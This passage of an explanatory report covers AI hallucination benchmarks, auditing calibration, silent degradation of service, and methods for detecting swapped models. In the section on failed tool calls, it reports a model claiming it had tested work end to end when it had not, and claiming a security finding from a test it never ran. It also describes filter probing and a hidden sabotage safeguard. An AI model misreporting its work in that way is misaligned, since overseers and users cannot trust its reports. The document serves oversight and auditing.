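A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for every model. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and hold back when it isn't. Exams have penalised wrong answers for a long time. The new part is to tell the model what the penalty is and to see whether its behaviour changes. With open rubrics the check raised scores at every penalty, including zero. (The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because there the check no longer abstained. It picked the better of the two answers, which would help under ordinary grading too.)

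The argument about incentives is sound as arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. It compares scores for finished models, and nobody trained a model under either rule to see whether it would guess less. Stating the penalty may also not be enough. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

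Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty, but still guess when a grieving customer asks without mentioning one. The airline could put a penalty in the system prompt, but like any instruction there, it would only change the probabilities of different answers. The three outcomes of right, wrong and abstain also don't cover a reply such as "I would guess that you can claim, but please check", which may be the most useful one.

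#### Whether guessing is inevitable

Two statements from people behind this research seem to contradict each other. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the research, calls hallucinations inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies this, since a model can abstain when uncertain.

They are talking about different stages of training. The mathematical result concerns a model fresh from pretraining, when it has only learned to imitate a large body of text. Under simplified assumptions, such a model gets at least as large a share of arbitrary facts wrong as the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Later training can teach the model to admit that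 it doesn't know a birthday, although so far this has worked only partly. (The theorem also assumes a kind of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities with which the model generates texts, and not the confidence it states to a user.)

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions with open answers. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each question once, with no tools, so it can't look anything up.

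Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions combined. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

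These figures come from different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" and the two Google models at "high". Each company defines its own settings, so the same word doesn't mean the same amount of computation. The setting affects the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

The rate also leaves out how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of its answers right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for the other models with a published net score:

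| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Each model's rate is calculated from a different set of questions, the ones it failed to get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it fails to get right. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

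Which of the four models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest. If it subtracted nine, Gemini 4 Argon would score about 30 and Claude Fable 5.2 about −30. This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told the models about such a penalty, and they might have abstained more if told. An airline that mostly cares about avoiding expensive mistakes should still look at the column of wrong answers before the column of right ones.

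Rates can change a lot from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the older set of questions fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. On the current set, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, so its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guesses more than it did.

A wrong guess now also lowers a model's score on the firm's main leaderboard. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises the expected combined score only if its chance of being right is above about 59%. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues ask for, although the break-even point changes with the model's accuracy.

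These figures don't give the airline its own agent's error rate, because its agent has a policy document and a booking database, while the benchmark allows no tools. The benchmark's rate doesn't measure calibration either, because it doesn't account for any confidence the model states.

### Why measuring calibration takes labels

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) gives a short proof that calibration can't, in general, be measured without paying experts to check the answers. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two situations, but with a different share of the answers right in each. Anyone who sees only the questions, answers and confidence can't tell the two situations apart, and so has to give the same estimate for both.

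Suppose the agent states 90% on each of 1,000 questions. In one situation 900 answers are right and the calibration error is zero. In the other 700 are right and the error is 20 percentage points. An estimate of 10 points is wrong by 10 in both cases, and any other estimate does worse in one of them. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does asking the agent to review itself. (Wang states the smallest possible worst-case error as one half, which would require the two situations to differ by 100 points. With a stated confidence of 90%, the gap can't exceed 90 points. The argument survives without that constant.)

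Wang applies the result to model judges and goes too far in concluding that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration. The proof concerns the worst case, where nothing the judge knows is connected to the truth. A judge that reads the current policy document knows something relevant, although the airline still needs some labels to find out how reliable the judge's verdicts are.

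#### Do rarer errors need larger audits?

Wang's further claim is that better models are harder to audit. The measure here is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. With m labelled answers and an error rate of ε, Wang finds that the best achievable precision for this measure is roughly

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as the confidence changes. For a fixed number of labels, this expression gets smaller as errors become rarer. A better model is therefore easier to audit to a fixed precision. It becomes harder only if the auditor also demands more precision as the errors become rarer.

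Solving for m gives about Lε/δ³ labels for a precision of δ. With L = 1, and ignoring constant factors that the formula leaves open, the two demands compare as follows:

| Error rate | Labels for a precision of 1 percentage point | Labels for a precision of half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The second demand is often the reasonable one. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, an audit that can be off by a percentage point can't distinguish well-placed confidence from confidence that takes no account of the errors. The difficulty is also clear without the formula. An auditor who labels 1,000 answers from an agent that is wrong once in 10,000 will probably see no errors, and so can't learn whether the agent was less confident when it was wrong.

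The exact rates require much stronger assumptions than the two-situation proof. Wang assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence, that most confidence scores lie close to the model's accuracy, and that the auditor cares about this particular measure of error. The lower and upper limits also differ by an unexplained logarithmic factor. Under this theory, an agent that searches documents or calls tools can be impossible to audit from end to end, because its accuracy may jump with a small change in confidence.

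The airline can avoid much of this difficulty. Wang shows that an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test, instead of taking answers as they come, needs only about ε/δ² labels. In the 1% case that means about 400 labels instead of 80,000, again ignoring constants. The airline could also have the agent use only three levels, such as "high", "medium" and "low". It would then have only three percentages to estimate and wouldn't need to assume anything about smoothness. With 1,000 labelled answers at a level where 90% are right, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

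### Whether people use the signal

A well-calibrated warning prevents no harm if the customer ignores it. Suppose the agent from the earlier table answers all 1,000 questions but marks the 300 answers with a confidence below 90% as doubtful. Of its 164 wrong answers, 130 carry the mark. If every customer who sees the mark checks with the staff, and the staff are always right, 34 people act on a wrong answer. That number rises to 99 if half of them check, and to 164 if nobody does.

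Customers over-rely on an answer when they act on it despite the signal and it is wrong, and under-rely when they reject a right answer because of the signal. A warning that makes people doubt everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Like agent A's constant 80%, a disclaimer under every reply, such as "AI can make mistakes", may be true, but it gives customers no reason to check one answer rather than another.

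Some users act on what a model tells them and others don't. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought his tickets, despite the link to the correct policy, while Lemkin tried to restore his database against the advice of Replit's agent. Two cases can't show how people respond in general, and neither can a benchmark that tests only the model.

The airline would have to test this on customers, or on volunteers in a simulated booking. It could use a fixed set of replies, some right and some wrong, and assign people at random to one of four versions:

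- The reply alone.
- The reply with a percentage beside it.
- The reply with its doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but".
- The reply with only the doubtful sentence highlighted.

The airline should compare how many people act on wrong replies and how many reject right ones under each version. Asking people how much they trust the agent is a weaker test, because someone can report less trust and still follow the advice. The airline needs nearly 400 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who act on a wrong reply. It should also repeat the test after some months of use, since people may stop reading a warning they have seen many times.

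An abstention is easier for the customer to handle than a warning, because it gives her no doubtful advice to misjudge. But she may ask again. The agent draws each reply at random, so if it abstains 80% of the time on a question it would otherwise answer wrongly, a customer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting the wrong answer at least once. If she gets four abstentions and one definite answer, she has no reason to think the answer is less reliable than the abstentions. The airline can prevent this by recording the first abstention in her booking and having its software send later versions of the same question to staff.

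## Service that gets worse without notice

Silent degradation is a fall in quality that nobody tells the user about. The airline's agent can hand over a question when its confidence is low, but some answers get worse because of problems the model has no information about. If the software cuts off the start of a long conversation, nothing in the remaining text shows that anything is missing. The agent's confidence may not drop, and the customer still sees a fluent reply.

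### How an answer gets worse

| Cause | How it works | In the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | The main model is busy or down, so the software sends the request to a smaller one | The smaller model overlooks the exception for open-return tickets |
| Compressed weights | The operator quantizes the model's parameters, or weights, which shifts the token probabilities | The agent picks the wrong fare rule a little more often |
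| Truncated context | The software drops the oldest part of a long conversation | The agent loses the message in which she mentioned that she had already flown |
| A failed tool call covered by a guess | A search returns an error or nothing, and the model continues the text anyway | The agent gives a claims deadline from memory |
| A serving bug | The programs that run the model choose tokens wrongly or send requests to the wrong server | Some customers get poor answers and others notice nothing |
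| A safeguard that weakens the answer | A filter flags a request, and the operator makes the reply less useful instead of refusing | A question that resembles refund fraud gets a vague reply |

Compression harms some models more than others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with versions compressed to 8 bits per parameter. On a mathematics test, the larger Llama 3 model scored about 36% with or without compression, while the smaller one's score fell from 20% to 15%.

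When a model covers a failed step with a guess, the guess is hard to spot because the text looks the same as a report of real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, lists examples from the company's own use. In one, the model told a colleague that it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded that it had found a security problem, based on a test it never ran.

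### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
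- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply to an English question could contain Thai characters, and code could contain obvious errors.
- A software update in the same week exposed a bug in the routine that finds the most probable tokens. Months earlier, engineers had added a workaround because the servers sometimes dropped the top token. They removed it when they thought they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a deeper fault.

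About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance that at least one will. In practice, routing was "sticky", so a person who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. Some users therefore got much worse service than the average suggests, while others saw nothing unusual.

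Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual feedback. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores hardly moved. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident record, linked to the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

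Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The technical account supports this, but a customer who received a bad answer in August could not have known whether a bug or a deliberate cut in quality caused it.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live servers, but seven months later it had to explain another decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline in its coding products to three changes made in March and April 2026. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and Anthropic told users about it in a product notice. The second was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps.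 The third was an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

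### OpenAI's change of model in mid-conversation

A switch can also be deliberate. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies came from a different model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" that might switch models when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented the idea more narrowly, as a safeguard for "acute distress". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could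 not turn the routing off and that it was unclear when a switch happened.

OpenAI chose the other model to handle such messages with more care, so a person in distress may well have received a better answer. But a subscriber who wanted GPT-4o's style received a reply from a model they had not chosen. OpenAI announced that switches would occur, but users had to ask which replies were affected, and those who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to do so.

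### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and planned to make some answers worse without telling users. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the card's original passage on this safeguard, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard covered requests about "frontier LLM development", such as designing the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal values or adding specially trained parameters. According to the passage, this would "not be visible to the user".

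Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Other requests, those involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs), went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. The launch announcement described these three visible safeguards but left out the hidden one.

Researchers objected strongly to the policy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called it "secret sabotage" (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said a model that automatically becomes less capable without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned" (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

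Anthropic changed its policy within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model with a notice, as in the other three categories. The revised system card of 11 June records the change.

Telling users about a switch to a weaker model matters even when that model's answer is good. A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published paper. Opus 4.8 did high-quality work, and the reader would not have known about the switch without being told.

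### Detecting a changed model from outside

A customer of an AI company, such as the airline, can check for changes in the model without the company's help. The easiest way is to ask the model its name, but this test is one of the weakest. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named the model family they belonged to, but not their size or whether they had been compressed. A line in the system prompt could also make many of them claim to be another company's model.

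A better method is to send the same prompts repeatedly and test whether the replies still follow the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. The airline could use it as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts and collect ten replies to each while the service is working well.
2. Collect ten new replies to each prompt later, with the same settings.
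3. For pairs of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Calculate the average for pairs of old replies, pairs of new replies and mixed pairs.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result is close to zero if nothing has changed.
5. Shuffle the old and new replies together many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the service has changed.

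Suppose every reply is a single word, and the agent used to answer "No" 80% of the time and "Ask" 20%. It now gives each answer half the time. Two old replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two new replies match with probability 0.5, as do an old reply and a new one. The result is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven of them differed from the models that Meta had published. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies they audited, Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclosed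 this.)

#### Occasional substitution

A provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests is much harder to catch. If it replaces a share s of the replies, every difference in the probabilities is multiplied by s, and the test result, which depends on the squares of these differences, is multiplied by s². In the one-word example, replacing 20% of the replies lowers the result from 0.18 to 0.0072, so the airline would need roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution. Consistent with this, when Cai and colleagues took 20% of the replies from a compressed model, the test flagged a difference about as often as it would have by chance.

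A fault that affects 0.8% of requests produces a signal 15,625 times weaker than a complete replacement does. Sticky routing can make the fault even harder to detect, because it might send all of an auditor's requests to healthy servers.

A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one reply per prompt, so an auditor could use varied, ordinary questions that are harder to recognise. As *DiFR* explains, the auditor scores each reply with a local copy of the model and ranks it against about 100 replies from that copy. If the provider runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs the model's weights to run the local copy, so the method doesn't work for closed models.

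#### Cheaper tests for constant monitoring

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token and compares the average logarithms of these probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with this method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. This method was also better at distinguishing slightly altered models from unaltered ones, scoring 0.915 against 0.670 on the scale where 0.5 is chance.

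They monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers in the equivalent of 31 years of monitoring a single service, or slightly more than one per service per year. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from text alone. To find prompts where two possible first tokens are almost tied, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. With a near tie, even a tiny change to the model can greatly change the output. Suppose two tokens have the same score and the temperature is 0.001. If an update raises one score by 0.01, the odds change from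 even to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. If the scores had been a full point apart, the same update would have had no visible effect. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, and the researchers tried it on 131 services.

#### A different output need not be a worse one

These tests detect change, whatever its cause. An honest provider may use a different temperature, a default system prompt or different software, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that such choices can look like a swapped model when the provider is compared with a single reference setup. Newer tests try to distinguish these choices from a real swap. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged 78% of cases when a different model was running, but only 8% when the same model ran at a slightly different temperature.

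An alarm is therefore a reason for the airline to retest its agent on labelled questions and ask the provider what changed, but it isn't proof of cheating. To establish which model wrote a particular reply, the airline needs an attestation or a proof of computation.

### Designs that make degradation visible

An operator can tell users much more easily than they can find out for themselves. Each option shows them something different:

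| Design | What the user learns | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model in each response | Which model the system used for this reply | Compressed weights or a bug behind the same name |
| Refuse openly | That the system declined, and the general reason | Weak answers to requests that it accepted |
| Stop when a requirement is not met | What is missing and what happens next | Requirements that nobody listed |
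| Mark partial results | Which parts the agent could not check | Errors in the other parts |
| Pin the version and publish changes | When the model or prompt changes | Undetected faults in the servers |

Anthropic's revised safeguards use the first two. Its apps show the user which model answered. Software that calls Fable 5 directly receives a refusal with a category by default. If the developer has asked for an automatic fallback, another model replies instead, and the response records the switch. If the airline built its agent on this service, its software would receive that record, but the airline would still have to tell the customer.

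Pinning means a customer keeps one version of a model until they choose to switch. It would not have protected anyone from the faults of August 2025, because the model's name and version did not change. A list of changes should therefore cover the prompts, tools and serving software as well as the model.

### Rebuilding the airline agent's fallback

Suppose the airline's agent now answers from memory when its document search fails, uses a smaller model when the main one is busy, and drops the start of any conversation that grows too long. The customer learns about none of this. The airline could replace this arrangement as follows:

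1. List what each kind of answer requires. Advice on bereavement fares needs the current policy clause, the customer's booking record, the full conversation and a model that has passed the airline's tests on fare questions.
2. Have ordinary software record whether each requirement was met, failed or was never checked. It should not accept the model's own statement that it looked something up.
3. If a search fails, try once more, with a limit of a few seconds.
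4. If the main model is busy, use the smaller one only for tasks it has passed, such as giving departure times, and name it beside the reply. Fare advice waits or goes to staff.
5. If a requirement for fare advice is still missing, block the model's draft and send a fixed message: "I can't open our bereavement policy at the moment, so I can't tell you whether you can claim. I have recorded your request at 14:05, and that time will count as the time of your claim. A colleague will reply by 18:00."
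6. If only part of the answer is affected, send the rest and mark the gap: "You paid $1,240. I could not check the deadline for claims."
7. Count these events, and alert an engineer when they exceed a set rate.
8. Break the search on purpose in a test copy every week, and confirm that the message appears.

In step 5, the software writes the message because a model that has failed to find the policy may still give a confident answer.

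The airline can estimate how many employees the new design requires. Suppose the agent handles a million conversations a day, the search fails in 2% of them, and the agent's guesses are wrong 30% of the time. The old design gives 6,000 customers a wrong answer every day. If the second attempt works nine times out of ten, the new design hands over 2,000 conversations a day, which would take ten employees handling 200 each. Without the second attempt, the airline would need 100 employees.

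### The case for silence

The best argument for degrading answers silently is that it makes a safeguard harder for attackers to probe. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a June statement in which Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker can change a prompt slightly, see whether the filter still flags it, and repeat until it passes. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had used this kind of feedback to get past Anthropic's filters. An answer that is only a little worse gives the attacker much less useful feedback.

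Because people can probe a visible filter, it has to block a wider area around the dangerous requests, including many harmless ones. Anthropic calls this area a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic says the hidden safeguard could be narrower and would have had very few false positives.

However, nobody outside the company could have checked that. Users who see a notice can complain about a mistaken block, which helps the developer correct the filter. A hidden filter provides no such feedback, and it could grow to affect more requests without anyone outside noticing. Even if it affects only 0.03% of requests, every researcher who works near the forbidden topic has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also asks why Anthropic did not use silence for cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater.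 Open refusal seems the better choice here, because a company can refuse without revealing which words triggered the filter, and it can suspend accounts that keep probing.

The argument about attackers also doesn't apply to a failed search, a busy server or compressed weights, but two others do. One is alarm fatigue, where people stop reading notices that appear all the time. The airline can avoid this by interrupting customers only when a fault could change what they should do, and recording other faults in a log or on a status page. It would interrupt a customer about a missing policy clause, for example, but not about a two-second delay.

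The other argument is that service should continue without interruption. A customer at the airport would rather get her gate number from a smaller model than wait for the main one, and a person in distress may not want a notice about software in the middle of a conversation. These are good reasons to keep the service running and to choose the wording and timing of a notice carefully. They don't justify hiding the switch from someone who looks for it, since a small label beside the reply wouldn't interrupt anyone.

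### Faults that nobody has detected

A system can report only the faults it has detected. In August 2025, a label reading "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been correct on every reply from a misconfigured server, so it would not have revealed the fault. If the airline's document search returns last year's policy without reporting an error, the agent will appear to meet every requirement in the new design. Customers may trust such an answer more because they have learned to expect a warning when something is wrong.

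The airline can look for these faults by regularly sending the live agent questions with known answers, but detecting small faults takes many questions. Suppose it sends 200 a day and the agent normally gets about four wrong, give or take two. A fault that reaches 0.8% of requests and makes half of those answers wrong would add less than one wrong answer a day, so it would take more than five weeks to stand out from the normal variation. A fault that reaches 16% of requests would add about 16 a day, and staff would notice at once. With 10,000 questions a day, even the smaller fault would become visible in about a day, as long as the questions are spread across many separate sessions. Otherwise, sticky routing could keep them all on healthy servers.
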